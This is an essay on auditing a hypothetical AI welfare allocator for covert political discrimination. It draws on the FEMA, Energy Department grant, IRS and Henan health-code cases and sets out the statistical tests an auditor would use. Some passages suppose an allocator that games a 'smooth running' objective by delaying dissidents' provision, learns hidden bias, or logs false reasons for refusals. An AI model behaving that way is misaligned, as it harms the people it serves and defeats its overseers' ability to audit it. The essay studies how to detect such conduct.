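# Auditing an AI Allocator for Covert Political Conditioning of Provision

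## What an AI allocator is and what political conditioning would look like

An AI allocator is an AI system that decides who receives goods, services or money, and when. It might set a pension supplement, rank families for a flat, fix the hours a carer visits, or share out electricity and computing time. Provision covers everything it delivers, including the amount, speed and quality, and the correction of errors. Its operators would normally publish rules that set out people's entitlements, meaning the provision the operators owe them, and the legitimate criteria on which provision may differ, such as household size or medical need. An audit for covert political conditioning tests whether provision also depends on political opinion, which is not one of those criteria.

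In a hypothetical household, two parents live with a teenage son and a grandmother who has dementia. The country's main allocator assigned them their flat four years ago. It also pays them a monthly income, sets their heating allowance, schedules a carer for the grandmother on weekday mornings and provides the computing time the son uses for schoolwork. In March the mother speaks at a lawful rally against the government's housing policy. In April the family asks for a carer on Saturdays as well, and the allocator refuses, citing lack of capacity. Capacity may really have been short, and the allocator also refuses many people who have never attended a rally. The family cannot tell from the refusal letter whether the mother's speech affected the decision.

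The mother is now a dissident, which here means a person who has lawfully opposed the allocator, its operators or the government, in public or in records the allocator can see. Covert political conditioning is the undisclosed dependence of a person's provision on their political views or acts. It is present if changing only the mother's politics, with everything the legitimate criteria cover held fixed, would change the chance of getting the Saturday carer, and no published rule provides for that. The ideal comparison is between this family in April with the rally and the same family in April without it. Nobody can observe both, so every audit method is a substitute for that comparison.

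### What exists now

The household is hypothetical. No AI system runs a whole economy's provision. Existing models score, rank or advise on particular budgets.

In 2025, staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, sorted American humanities grants for cancellation by asking ChatGPT whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the staff never told the model how they defined DEI.

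The most direct evidence on welfare budgets comes from an experiment in *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Four commercial language models divided a hypothetical national social budget across twelve spending areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with 40 to 45% in real European budgets. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were already old when the experiment was run in April 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that such models may support expert deliberation on public budgets but should not replace it.

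*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether their own share of scarce goods was acceptable, in settings that included refugees and disaster-relief supplies. In the main comparison, which used pirates dividing treasure, the models' answers matched human participants' answers between 55% and 67% of the time. The paper also points out that older decision-support systems ran on explicit rules that someone could check, and that language models do not.

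Each of these cases covers only part of an allocator's job, and two of the three come from a laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how a system serving a whole country would behave. The grant case does show that officials will hand over a funding decision without first writing down the criterion.

### Power over subsistence

The fear behind the household's story is much older than computers. Writing about judges' pay in *The Federalist 79*, Hamilton (1788) said that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." A legislature that could cut a judge's salary could pressure the judge without ever giving an order, so the proposed American constitution allowed the salary to rise but never to fall during the judge's time in office. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who lives on what the allocator provides. Hamilton also noted that some state constitutions had already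 promised judges permanent salaries, but the wording was loose and in some cases legislatures had found ways around it. An entitlement protects its holder only as far as it is definite, so the discretionary parts of provision, such as a Saturday carer or a quicker repair, leave the most room for pressure.

In *The Revolution Betrayed*, Trotsky described this power in use. In the purge of 1935 and 1936, the Soviet Communist Party expelled hundreds of thousands of members, and the police arrested the most active oppositionists among them. Stalin used the party newspaper *Pravda* to advise local bodies not to give the others work. Where the state is the only employer, Trotsky wrote, "this means death by slow starvation." Trotsky led the faction under attack, so he was not a neutral witness, but his reasoning does not depend on his numbers.

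Hayek (1944) opened a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* with the remark, in slightly different wording. In Hayek's version, "opposition" means starvation, while in the English text of Trotsky's book, the advice to withhold work means starvation. An auditor should care about the difference because Trotsky was reporting something officials did, whereas Hayek's wording describes the position of anyone who opposes a sole employer.

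Hayek supported the general claim by arguing that in a competitive economy, a person turned away by one supplier can go to another. An authority directing the whole economy would leave people no alternative, and it could "discriminate between persons to any degree it liked". He thought letting people spend their income as they please would not help much, since the authority would still control production. He accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, which he considered compatible with general freedom. But he left open whether people living on it should indefinitely keep all the same liberties as everyone else, which fits awkwardly with the book's defence of freedom.

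Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, considered what dissidents need in order to organise as well as to eat. They need a living, money for meetings, pamphlets and airtime, and people willing to sell them paper and rent them a hall. In a market, a few rich patrons can fund an unpopular cause, as Friedrich Engels did, and a paper merchant will sell to anyone who pays. If the state is the only supplier, dissidents need the consent of the people they oppose at each step. Friedman accepted that dissent could have a cost, but thought the cost should be "tolerable and not prohibitive". By that standard, a penalty far short of starvation can still be too much, since even a modest loss may be prohibitive for a household with nothing to spare.

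One of Friedman's own examples partly counts against his argument. From 1947 Hollywood blacklisted about 150 writers as suspected Communists or sympathisers, and Friedman says the blacklist failed because producers wanted good scripts and bought them under false names. But the blacklist did not formally end until around 1959, and until then the writers had only a partial exit, because they had to work in secret. Private suppliers can evidently impose political conditions too, if they act together.

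The subsistence argument shows that whoever controls provision can withhold it from critics, but not that they will. Many governments supply a large part of their citizens' income and housing without starving their critics, presumably partly because of courts, elections and civil-service rules. Whether a given allocator withholds provision for political reasons is an empirical question. Hayek and Friedman could not answer it by reasoning about economic systems, but an audit might.

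### Open and covert conditioning

Stalin's advice in *Pravda* was open conditioning, since anyone could read it. An open penalty deters people who have not yet said anything, and its victims know exactly what to complain about.

Covert conditioning works differently, by taking time and energy from people who have already spoken out. A family without a Saturday carer spends its Saturdays at home, and an organiser who has to appeal against every second decision has fewer evenings for meetings. The operator can deny that any given refusal was political, because each one comes with an ordinary reason. Such reasons are easy to produce after the fact. In the humanities case, CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that DOGE staff acknowledged they had not examined the applications, and that they used ChatGPT to help come up with rationales for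 ending the grants.

A secret penalty can still deter people from speaking out, because they respond to the penalty they believe in. Roughly, speaking out has to be worth more to them than *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss of provision they fear and *p* is their own estimate of its probability. That estimate comes largely from stories. Hearing about three neighbours who lost something after a rally can raise *p* considerably, so stories can deter people as an announcement would, even while the operator denies the practice.

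An allocator with no political conditioning would produce the same stories. Suppose it refuses 2% of requests, regardless of politics, and everyone makes one request a month. Then more than a fifth of dissidents (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215, if the refusals are independent) will be refused at least once within a year by chance alone, and some of those refusals will come just after a speech or a petition. An audit is therefore useful even when there is no conditioning to find, because a credible negative result gives frightened people a reason to lower *p*.

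### Where the conditioning could come from

The simplest source of political conditioning is an instruction from the operator, such as a rule, a prompt or a list of words. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that federal agencies admitted using keywords on diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to screen and terminate over a thousand grants at the University of California. Those lists sorted projects by topic, not people by their opposition to the government, but a filter on protest records would be no harder to build.

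A model can learn bias in training without being instructed to discriminate. If it learns from caseworkers' past decisions, it will also learn any bias those caseworkers had against people they considered troublemakers. Language models can also acquire political leanings. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite an earlier study by Rozado, who gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 conversational systems. The systems that developers had fine-tuned with human feedback leaned left, and the base models did not answer consistently. The two researchers' own budget results show a strong distributive tendency that nobody had asked for, in the small share given to pensions. But a lean on a questionnaire or across a national budget does not show that a model would treat particular people worse, and their experiment did not test for that.

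Conditioning could also arise without anyone intending it if the operators reward the system for smooth running, measured by few strikes, few complaints and accurate forecasts of demand. People who organise strikes make all of these worse. A system that optimises hard for the score could end up delaying those people's provision because the score then improves. It could just as well end up paying them more, which would also be conditioning, in the other direction. This is conjecture based on how optimisation works, not an observation of any working welfare system.

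In practice the sources can mix. When officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, they gave ChatGPT the instruction and left it to interpret the key term. Government lawyers then argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", WTOP News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

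An audit of effects can likewise proceed without identifying their source. The family lacks a Saturday carer whether an official, a training set or a badly chosen objective caused the loss, and the auditor can compare refusal rates in each case. The operator holds most of the evidence about the source, so an auditor who had to identify the source first would in effect need the operator's permission to begin. In the grant case, it took a lawsuit and sworn depositions to obtain that evidence.

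The source of the conditioning matters once it has been found, because it affects who is to blame and how to fix the problem. The operator can withdraw an instruction, but has to retrain a biased model or rewrite an objective. The source also matters a little before then, since an instruction can include an exception for auditors and a bias picked up in training probably will not.

### A running example and some statistical terms

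In a hypothetical example, an allocator serves 10 million recipients, of whom 50,000 (0.5%) are known dissidents. Each month it makes one discretionary decision per person, such as whether to provide the Saturday carer, and it normally refuses 2%. Without conditioning, it refuses 200,000 people a month, about 1,000 of them dissidents. If covert conditioning raises the dissidents' refusal rate to 3%, they receive about 500 more refusals a month, but the overall refusal rate rises only from 2% to 2.005%, which nobody watching the totals would notice.

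The auditor starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect that a test can reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that dissidents are refused at the same rate as comparable other people. Even if that is true, the monthly count of refusals for dissidents will vary by chance around 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31 (√(50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). A month with 1,040 refusals would therefore be unremarkable, but 1,500 would be sixteen standard deviations above the expected count.

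Few auditors will hold all 50,000 records. Suppose one has a random sample of 1,000 dissidents, for whom the null hypothesis predicts 20 refusals in a month. If the auditor raises the alarm at 29 or more refusals, an innocent allocator will still set it off about 3% of the time, and each such alarm is a false positive. If the auditor repeats the test on a fresh sample every month for a year, the innocent allocator has roughly a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm at least once.

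Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. With 1,000 dissidents and an alarm set at 29 refusals, the power is only about 60% against a true refusal rate of 3%, and below 10% against a true rate of 2.2%. Lowering the alarm to 25 would catch more real gaps but also flag more innocent allocators. The absence of an alarm in a small sample is therefore weak evidence of innocence. The same caution applies to published work. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used six runs in each group to test the null hypothesis that their four models allocate alike, and groups that small can reliably reveal only large differences.

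A proxy is a non-political input that carries information about a person's politics. An operator can remove every political field from the allocator's data but leave the postcode. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million recipients live in one district, and 10,000 of them are dissidents. A resident of that district is then twenty times as likely to be a dissident as the average recipient (10% against 0.5%). If the allocator refuses more requests from that district alone, the change applies to a fifth of all dissidents and less than 1% of everybody else, even though the allocator used no political records in any decision.

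## How political discrimination in public provision has been uncovered

An operator who treats dissidents worse has no reason to disclose it, and the totals will not show it. Outsiders have still caught administrations sorting people by their politics, usually because someone left a trace, carelessly or in good faith. Three American cases and one Chinese case show what those traces look like. All four are evidence of how human officials get caught, and an AI allocator might leave fewer traces.

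### Skipped homes after Hurricane Milton

Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck Florida within two weeks of each other in the autumn of 2024. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), sent crews door to door to help survivors apply for aid. One crew in Highlands County skipped homes with signs supporting Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president. The residents could still get aid, but it came later and took more effort to get. FEMA later sent staff back to the neighbourhoods.

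The dates come from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2025), filed under the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. On 22 October the crew leader, Marn'i Washington, told her crew to avoid homes with Trump signs. That day two members wrote in Survey123, the program for recording visits, that they had skipped properties because of a "Trump flag". By 27 October five members had made such entries. Washington also put the instruction in a group chat, next to advice not to go anywhere alone. Crew members had started reporting her by 24 October. The Daily Wire's *FEMA Official Ordered Relief Workers To Skip Houses With Trump Signs* made a whistleblower complaint public. When a manager asked Washington about the instruction on 29 October, she denied it. FEMA fired her in November.

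The notes are good evidence because the people who typed them were apparently just explaining their work to colleagues. The notes were also available from the first day. According to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*, auditors pointed out that FEMA could have caught the problem sooner, but the agency did not require senior officials to read them.

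Washington said she was protecting her staff, and that the crew avoided only homes with both a Trump sign and some further indication of hostility, such as a threat to shoot trespassers. Such a threat is a legitimate criterion, and FEMA staff generally stay away from properties that display one. But her chat message mentioned only Trump, and she gave the first instruction before the crew had knocked on any doors. The Special Counsel also found no written report of a safety concern at any home in the county with a Trump sign. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because FEMA had no formal system for reporting threats at the time, a former senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs*).

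Washington also said she was following orders, but investigators found no such order. Blaze Media's *DHS investigation confirms FEMA left Trump supporters to fend for themselves* (2026) quotes a passage of the DHS Inspector General's report that dates the first note about a home skipped for its political signs to 19 October, three days before Washington's first recorded instruction and a day or so before she took over the crew. Either one of the dates is wrong or somebody skipped a home for this reason without any instruction from her.

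The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published that report in August 2026 and counted 11 skipped homes. Crews had canvassed 744,288 locations after the two hurricanes. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA at the time, said the two numbers reinforced her confidence that the incident was isolated. They are poor support for that, because the count includes only homes where a canvasser chose to write down a political reason, and FEMA did not require crews to explain why they had skipped a home. Crews made no contact at 555,374 of the locations. If they had skipped even one in a thousand of those for political reasons without noting it, the true figure would be over 500. Nothing suggests that they did, but the count could not have revealed it. A letter from the Office of Rep. Bilirakis cites FEMA insiders who put the number at twenty or more.

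Dividing 11 by the total number of locations in two disaster zones gives a figure that mostly reflects how few of them one crew visited. A fairer test would compare homes with and without Trump signs on the same streets, visited by the same crew.

### The wider claims about FEMA, and the lost records

The DHS Privacy Office had already gone much further in October 2025, when it concluded that FEMA had unlawfully collected information about survivors' political beliefs and used it to skip homes, in a pattern going back to Hurricane Ida in 2021. It counted 102 potential violations: 3 in 2021, 22 in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 68 in 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), the office concluded from these counts that political targeting rose in election years.

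The counts do not establish that. Crews made more than 744,000 visits after two hurricanes in autumn 2024, so that year would probably have produced more notes of every kind. Identifying a trend would require comparing the notes with the number of visits in each year. More than 80% of the cases involved messages about guns, and only about 15% mentioned Trump. Gun signs are hard to classify. "Shoot on sight" is a reason to stay away, but a flag celebrating the right to bear arms is closer to a political opinion. A canvasser who treats the flag as a threat is using it as a proxy for political opinion, perhaps without realising it.

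Cohen reported for CNN, in *An investigation into FEMA didn't fit Trump's narrative*, that the Privacy Office found no directive from FEMA's leaders and that its report did not show that survivors had lost aid because of the notes. An earlier investigation, begun under President Biden and finished under Trump, had found no systemic problem. Cameron Hamilton, Trump's acting head of FEMA when it ended, stood by that result and described himself as a lifelong Republican. A senior FEMA official told Cohen that the head of the Privacy Office seemed to have reached his conclusion in advance. The office also looked only at Biden's four years, so it could not compare them with another administration.

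The Inspector General wrote that he could not assess whether the bias was systemic because FEMA's records had been lost. His auditors had asked for the records of other disasters in March 2025, but FEMA delayed. In September 2025, the contractor shut down the system that held them because Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had not acted on FEMA's request to renew the contract. Her own policy required her to approve any spending above $100,000. A source told Blaze Media that FEMA kept an export of the data, but in a format that nobody can search without a new system. The crews had worked on tablets and left no paper records.

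A month after the shutdown, Noem announced that FEMA employees had "systematically refused" to visit Trump supporters. Hers was the broadest accusation, and she had let lapse the contract that would have allowed an independent check of it. The lapse may have been due only to a slow approval process, but whether or not it was deliberate, it kept the audit from testing Noem's claim or Criswell's denial.

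Some of the remedies could make future discrimination harder to detect. The DHS Privacy Office advised FEMA to replace free-text notes with dropdown menus so that crews would stop recording political opinions. A canvasser with a dropdown menu would probably have chosen "safety concern", leaving no record of the words "Trump flag". FEMA has also stopped its own door-to-door visits and now helps survivors at fixed locations that state and local officials choose using data. Nobody will be able to tell from field notes whether those locations favour anyone's supporters.

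### Energy grants and the 2024 vote

In October 2025 the US Energy Department cancelled more than 300 awards, worth $7.56 billion, for battery plants, hydrogen projects, grid upgrades and carbon capture. The evidence of discrimination was an obvious pattern in the cancellations themselves. *Court says Trump admin illegally blocked billions in clean energy grants* (Daly, 2026) reported that the affected projects were in 16 states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024. All the recipients except one were based in states where Trump had not won a majority, according to the ruling quoted in NOTUS's *Federal Judge Rules Trump's Energy Project Cuts Are Unlawful*.

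Chance cannot plausibly explain that. Suppose, generously, that 90% of all the department's awards were in such states, and that it cancelled 200 awards without regard to the vote. The probability that at most one of the 200 would be elsewhere is about one in 60 million. But this calculation assumes that the cancellations were independent, and a department that closed a single programme concentrated on the west coast could produce a lopsided geographic pattern without any political motive.

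The projects that kept their funding are stronger evidence against that objection than the arithmetic is. *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states* (King, 2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta noted the department had kept nearly identical projects in states that Trump won. For example, hydrogen projects in California and the Pacific Northwest lost their funding, while one in Texas and another spanning West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania kept theirs. If hydrogen no longer fit the administration's priorities, the Texas project should have lost its funding too.

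In court, the government's lawyers did not dispute that it had chosen grants mainly by how each state had voted, and Mehta wrote that they "freely admit" it. They argued that this was lawful. In December one of them claimed that the president could cancel every discretionary grant meant for states that had voted against him, according to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*. Outside court, however, the department said that it had evaluated the awards individually and found that they did not justify the money.

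On 12 January 2026 Mehta ruled that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because nothing connected a state's vote with the department's energy goals. He restored only the seven awards at issue in the lawsuit, worth nearly $28 million, or less than 0.4% of the total, although some headlines suggested that billions would be returned. He added that a decision is not unlawful merely because political considerations were present. An auditor who proves political conditioning has therefore not necessarily proved that the law was broken.

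Mehta rejected the other claim, that the government had retaliated against protected speech in violation of the First Amendment, because the city of Saint Paul and its fellow grantees could not assert the rights of the residents who had cast the votes. The penalty fell on organisations, which do not vote, and on the Trump supporters their projects would have served. People and organisations in that position can show unequal treatment much more easily than punishment for their own opinions. The same difficulty is likely to recur wherever an official uses a group as a proxy for political opinion.

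The litigation continues. In April 2026 Mehta refused a permanent injunction because the grantees lacked standing to seek one, according to the case summary *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* (Mustafa, Martire and Ligon, 2025, later updated). Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that month that the department would appeal but had to wait for a final decision (Bloomberg Government, *Energy Department Will Continue Fight Over Grant Funding Cuts*, 2026). A group of states has brought a separate case over energy and infrastructure grants, which the court refused to dismiss in June (Oregon Department of Justice, *Energy and Infrastructure Grant Terminations*, 2026). The Energy Department's own watchdog has also announced an audit of all the cancellations. Nobody has yet tested the claim of individual review for the awards outside the first lawsuit.

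### Tax-exempt applications at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, decides which organisations qualify for tax exemption. Some exempt groups may campaign in elections only to a limited extent, so IRS staff had a legitimate reason to look for campaigning. From 2010, they looked for it partly by checking organisations' names.

*Inappropriate Criteria Were Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2013), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes how Internal Revenue Service staff circulated a spreadsheet called the "Be On the Look Out" list. It included an instruction to pull applications that mentioned the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Fuller criteria also covered the words "Patriots" and "9/12 Project", and statements criticising how the country was being run. The audit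 began after applicants complained to members of Congress about long waits and intrusive questions. The spreadsheet was evidence of a written rule, which individual complaints could not provide.

The groups mostly lost time. The auditors examined 296 applications that staff had set aside as potentially political. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and rejected none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open, some after more than three years. An auditor who compared only rejections would have missed these delays.

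The 2013 audit concentrated on conservative groups, and critics soon asked how other groups had been treated, since "progressive" had also appeared on the lists. The Inspector General replied in a letter that June. Staff had sent every application with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in the name for political review, but only 6 of the 20 with "progress" or "progressive". The gap is large even for such small numbers, though it may slightly overstate the difference in treatment, because a group with "progress" in its name might have a nonpolitical aim, such as repairing a town square.

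A follow-up from the same office, *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), examined seventeen further criteria from 2004 to 2013. Several referred to left-leaning groups, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and successors to ACORN, a network of community organisers. Some of those groups had also waited a long time and answered unnecessary questions. The IRS was still at fault, since delaying groups for their political names is wrong whatever their politics, but the findings changed the accusation against it. Evidence from one side can show that its members were treated badly, but not whether the other side was treated the same way. An auditor who wants to allege partisan bias, rather than just a crude political filter, has to collect evidence from both.

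The staff's motives are less clear. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2015 without charges, blaming mismanagement and poor judgment. As with FEMA, some records were missing. The hard drive of Lois Lerner, the official in charge of exempt organisations, failed in 2011, and in 2014 IRS employees erased backup tapes that may have held as many as 24,000 of her emails. The Inspector General found no evidence that they erased the tapes to hide anything.

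### Red health codes in Henan

In April 2022 several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from around the country planned a June protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. At the time, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to take a train or enter most public buildings. A red code meant that the holder was considered a Covid infection risk and had to quarantine.

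As depositors reached the city, their health codes began to turn red. They compared experiences in chat groups and with reporters, and all of them had money in the frozen banks. Some who had not travelled scanned a Zhengzhou location code from home, and their health codes turned red too.

The story spread quickly, and on 22 June the city's Communist Party discipline commission confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had never come to Zhengzhou. There was no medical reason to give those 871 people red codes, because someone who had stayed in another province could not have caught or spread anything in the city. The commission blamed five officials and said the two most senior had ordered the change without authorisation.

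It left much unexplained, including how a list of bank customers had reached a public health system and whether anyone above the five had approved. The commission belongs to the same party apparatus as the officials it punished, so outsiders had only its account of how far up responsibility went. Of the four cases, this one worked most like an AI allocator, because a small number of people changed an entry in a database and the restriction then applied automatically wherever each depositor went.

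### Traces an AI allocator might not leave

These cases are a skewed sample because they are the ones that came to light. Officials who discriminate quietly, by small amounts and without writing anything down, do not end up in an inspector general's report. The Highlands County case probably became known partly because someone clumsily named a candidate in a chat message.

The FEMA notes and complaints existed because Washington needed other people to carry out her instruction, and any of them could record it, repeat it or object. An AI allocator doesn't need people to carry out such an instruction. A few engineers might know about a filter on protest records, but if the bias came from training data, perhaps nobody would know. The allocator may well log a reason for each refusal, but the logged reason might not be the real one.

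A written rule like the IRS spreadsheet is more likely to survive, at least where an operator gave an explicit instruction. In the humanities-grant cancellations of 2025, the question that officials put to ChatGPT was such a rule. A preference that a model learned in training isn't written down in this way, but it may still be detectable in the model's behavior.

Admissions are less dependable. The Energy Department's lawyers conceded the pattern in litigation while arguing that it was legal. An operator that has promised the public it will be politically neutral could not make that argument without giving up the promise, and would more likely deny the discrimination.

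Timing exposed the Henan officials because they penalised more than a thousand people within days, using a colour that everyone could see. An allocator could spread penalties over a year and vary them, delaying one household's repair and denying another a Saturday carer. People comparing their experiences in a chat group would then see no obvious pattern.

The trace most likely to survive is a difference in treatment between dissidents and matched comparators, because an allocator that treats dissidents worse must treat somebody else better. Outsiders can detect this difference only if they can see what both groups receive. Energy grants are public, but a neighbour's care hours are not. Outsiders also rarely have a list of the people at risk. Researchers studying Venezuela had the Maisanta list, which named people who had petitioned against the president.

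Investigators also need to know whether each side qualified for aid. Government Executive reports that congressional Democrats have cited a media report that Trump approved 89% of disaster requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, and 23% from states under Democratic leadership. That gap alone could reflect worse storms in Republican states. According to Cohen, Trump also approved aid for Missouri although the damage was below FEMA's threshold, and refused it to Maryland and Washington state although their damage far exceeded the threshold. Three states prove little about the whole programme, but this comparison is more telling because the threshold does not depend on anyone's politics.

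## Defining worse treatment and identifying dissidents safely

An auditor needs a claim specific enough for records to refute. "The allocator punishes people who protest" is too vague, because it doesn't specify who counts as a protester, what the punishment is or when it should appear. For the household without a Saturday carer, a testable claim might be that families with a member who spoke at a registered demonstration this spring waited longer for decisions on extra care, over the following six months, than families of the same size and assessed need. Fixing the claim before the records arrive also stops the auditor from searching them for whichever difference looks worst.

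A claim this narrow will miss an allocator that cuts dissidents' computing time but not their care. The auditor therefore has to write down several claims in advance, although each one raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Worse treatment without a refusal

Refusals are easy to count but are a poor guide to worse treatment on their own, as the long delays to Tea Party groups' tax applications showed. An allocator can treat a household worse in at least six ways without refusing it anything.

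| What gets worse | In the household's case | What an auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The carer stays 45 minutes instead of 60 | Minutes, money or energy delivered |
| Delay | A decision takes nine weeks instead of three | Days from request to decision, and from decision to delivery |
| Quality | A different carer comes every week | Staff turnover, missed visits, repeat repairs |
| Verification demands | The family must send a new medical certificate every month | Documents requested, hours spent supplying them |
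| Error correction | An underpayment from May is still outstanding in September | Days from report to repayment |
| Appeals | The family's appeal waits behind newer ones | Days to a hearing, share of appeals that succeed |

Verification demands can turn into refusals that look like the applicant's fault. If a family misses the deadline for its fourth certificate, its application will be marked "incomplete", and an auditor who studies only complete applications will miss the case. The auditor has to count applicants from their first contact to include those who gave up. Requests that are still open must also be included, because leaving them out removes the longest waits. Their final waiting times are unknown, so the auditor should count each as having lasted at least until the day of the audit.

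Slow error correction is perhaps the hardest kind of worse treatment to spot, because the allocator doesn't have to create any errors. If ordinary mistakes affect 1% of payments, whatever the recipient's politics, the allocator can disadvantage dissidents just by correcting their payments later than other people's.

### The gap between dissidents and comparable others

Once the auditor has chosen a measure, the basic quantity is the average difference between dissidents and other people with the same legitimate criteria:

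*G* = Σₓ *w*(*x*) × [*Ȳ*₁(*x*) − *Ȳ*₀(*x*)]

Here *Y* is the measured provision, such as weekly hours of care, and *x* is one combination of legitimate criteria, such as a two-person household with high medical need. *Ȳ*₁(*x*) is the average provision for dissidents with that combination, and *Ȳ*₀(*x*) is the average for everyone else with it. The weight *w*(*x*) is the share of all dissidents who have that combination, and Σₓ sums over all combinations. A negative *G* means dissidents get less. If *Y* counts refusals or days of waiting, worse treatment makes *G* positive.

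Suppose dissidents get 9 hours a week if their need is moderate and 19 if it is high, while others get 10 and 20. Suppose also that 80% of dissidents have moderate need, compared with 50% of others. The plain averages are then 11 hours for dissidents and 15 for others. Three hours of that four-hour gap reflect the difference in need, and the remaining hour reflects worse treatment at the same level of need, so *G* is −1.

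*G* can be negative even if dissidents' treatment did not worsen after they protested. If they got 9 hours both before and after protesting, while others got 10 throughout, *G* is −1, but bad service may have driven them to protest. To look for a penalty, the auditor subtracts the change among comparable others from the change among dissidents. The result is zero in this case, and −1 if dissidents dropped from 10 hours to 9 while the others stayed at 10. It is also −1 if dissidents stayed at 10 while the others rose to 11, which a dissident looking only at her own care plan would not notice.

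A fall in someone's provision is better evidence of punishment than a low level, but it can have another cause. Someone who loses her job may join a protest against layoffs in the same month that her housing supplement changes. A test for falls will also miss people whose provision dropped before the records begin, which probably includes the best-known dissidents. An auditor should therefore calculate both the level of provision and any fall in it.

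### Adjusting for the wrong things

The formula holds only legitimate criteria fixed, but an operator may urge the auditor to adjust for other factors too. Suppose the allocator keeps a "reliability score" that no published rule mentions, and refuses 2% of requests from people with high scores and 10% from people with low ones. Normally, one recipient in ten has a low score. After a demonstration, the allocator marks down 400 of 1,000 dissidents, in addition to the 100 who already had low scores, so half of the dissidents now have low scores. The following table compares all 1,000 dissidents with 10,000 other people who match them on the legitimate criteria.

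| Reliability score | Dissidents | Refused | Rate | Others | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 10 | 2% | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Low | 500 | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

The bottom row has a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An auditor who compares only people with equal scores finds no gap, because the allocator imposed the penalty through the score. Adjusting for the score hides the penalty, even though it looks more careful. Statisticians call a variable like this score a bad control.

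*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mistake in American discrimination law. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap, even though the employees were challenging the diploma rule itself. Likewise, when lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a comparison within each neighbourhood would have shown no discrimination.

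Leaving out a relevant factor can cause the opposite error. If the published rules let the allocator consider missed appointments, and dissidents happen to miss more of them, an audit that ignores appointments will find a gap even without political conditioning. The auditor should adjust for the published criteria, but use values from before the act of dissent or from a source the allocator doesn't control, such as the grandmother's doctor. If "reliability" is a published criterion, the auditor still has to find out what lowers the score.

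Jung and colleagues propose estimating from all the available data how strongly each case justifies a decision, then comparing groups at equal values of that estimate. They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, using the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance, and the disparities were much larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded variable. For home care, the equivalent might be the chance of a serious fall without a carer. But the method needs a clearly measurable objective and accurate records. If the allocator's assessments understate dissidents' needs, the estimates will too.

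### Why flat entitlements are easiest to audit

Suppose the published rule is that every adult receives 1,000 euros on the first of the month. There are no criteria to hold fixed, and the correct value of *Y* is known in advance. Anyone who receives 960 euros can detect the shortfall without a comparison group and without telling anyone their politics, and the operator then has to explain the missing 40 euros. The household was refused for "lack of capacity", a reason nobody can check in this way.

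Every extra criterion gives the operator another possible explanation and leaves the auditor with fewer people to compare. Five criteria with four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 dissidents would average about one person per combination.

That is a reason to make provision flat where possible. But a grandmother with dementia needs more care than her grandson, and a rule that ignored this would be easy to audit but unjust. Even with flat amounts, the allocator could treat some people worse by demanding an identity check from them before each payment. Operators could still pay everyone the same core amount and keep discretionary additions separate, so that shortfalls in the core are easy to see.

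### Ways to learn who is a dissident

For the discretionary part, the auditor has to know who the dissidents are. Only dissent that the allocator could have seen or inferred matters, so public acts are the natural starting point. Speaking at a rally, signing an open letter or standing for an opposition party leaves a dated record, so the auditor can test whether provision fell afterwards. But the people on such records tend to be prominent, and an allocator might treat them with special care because they would complain loudly.

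Auditors can find less outspoken dissidents through membership lists. An opposition party or a union could ask its members for consent and pass on the names of those who agree. Some of these members will have joined years ago, and the allocator may not know that others belong, which would make any gap in treatment look smaller.

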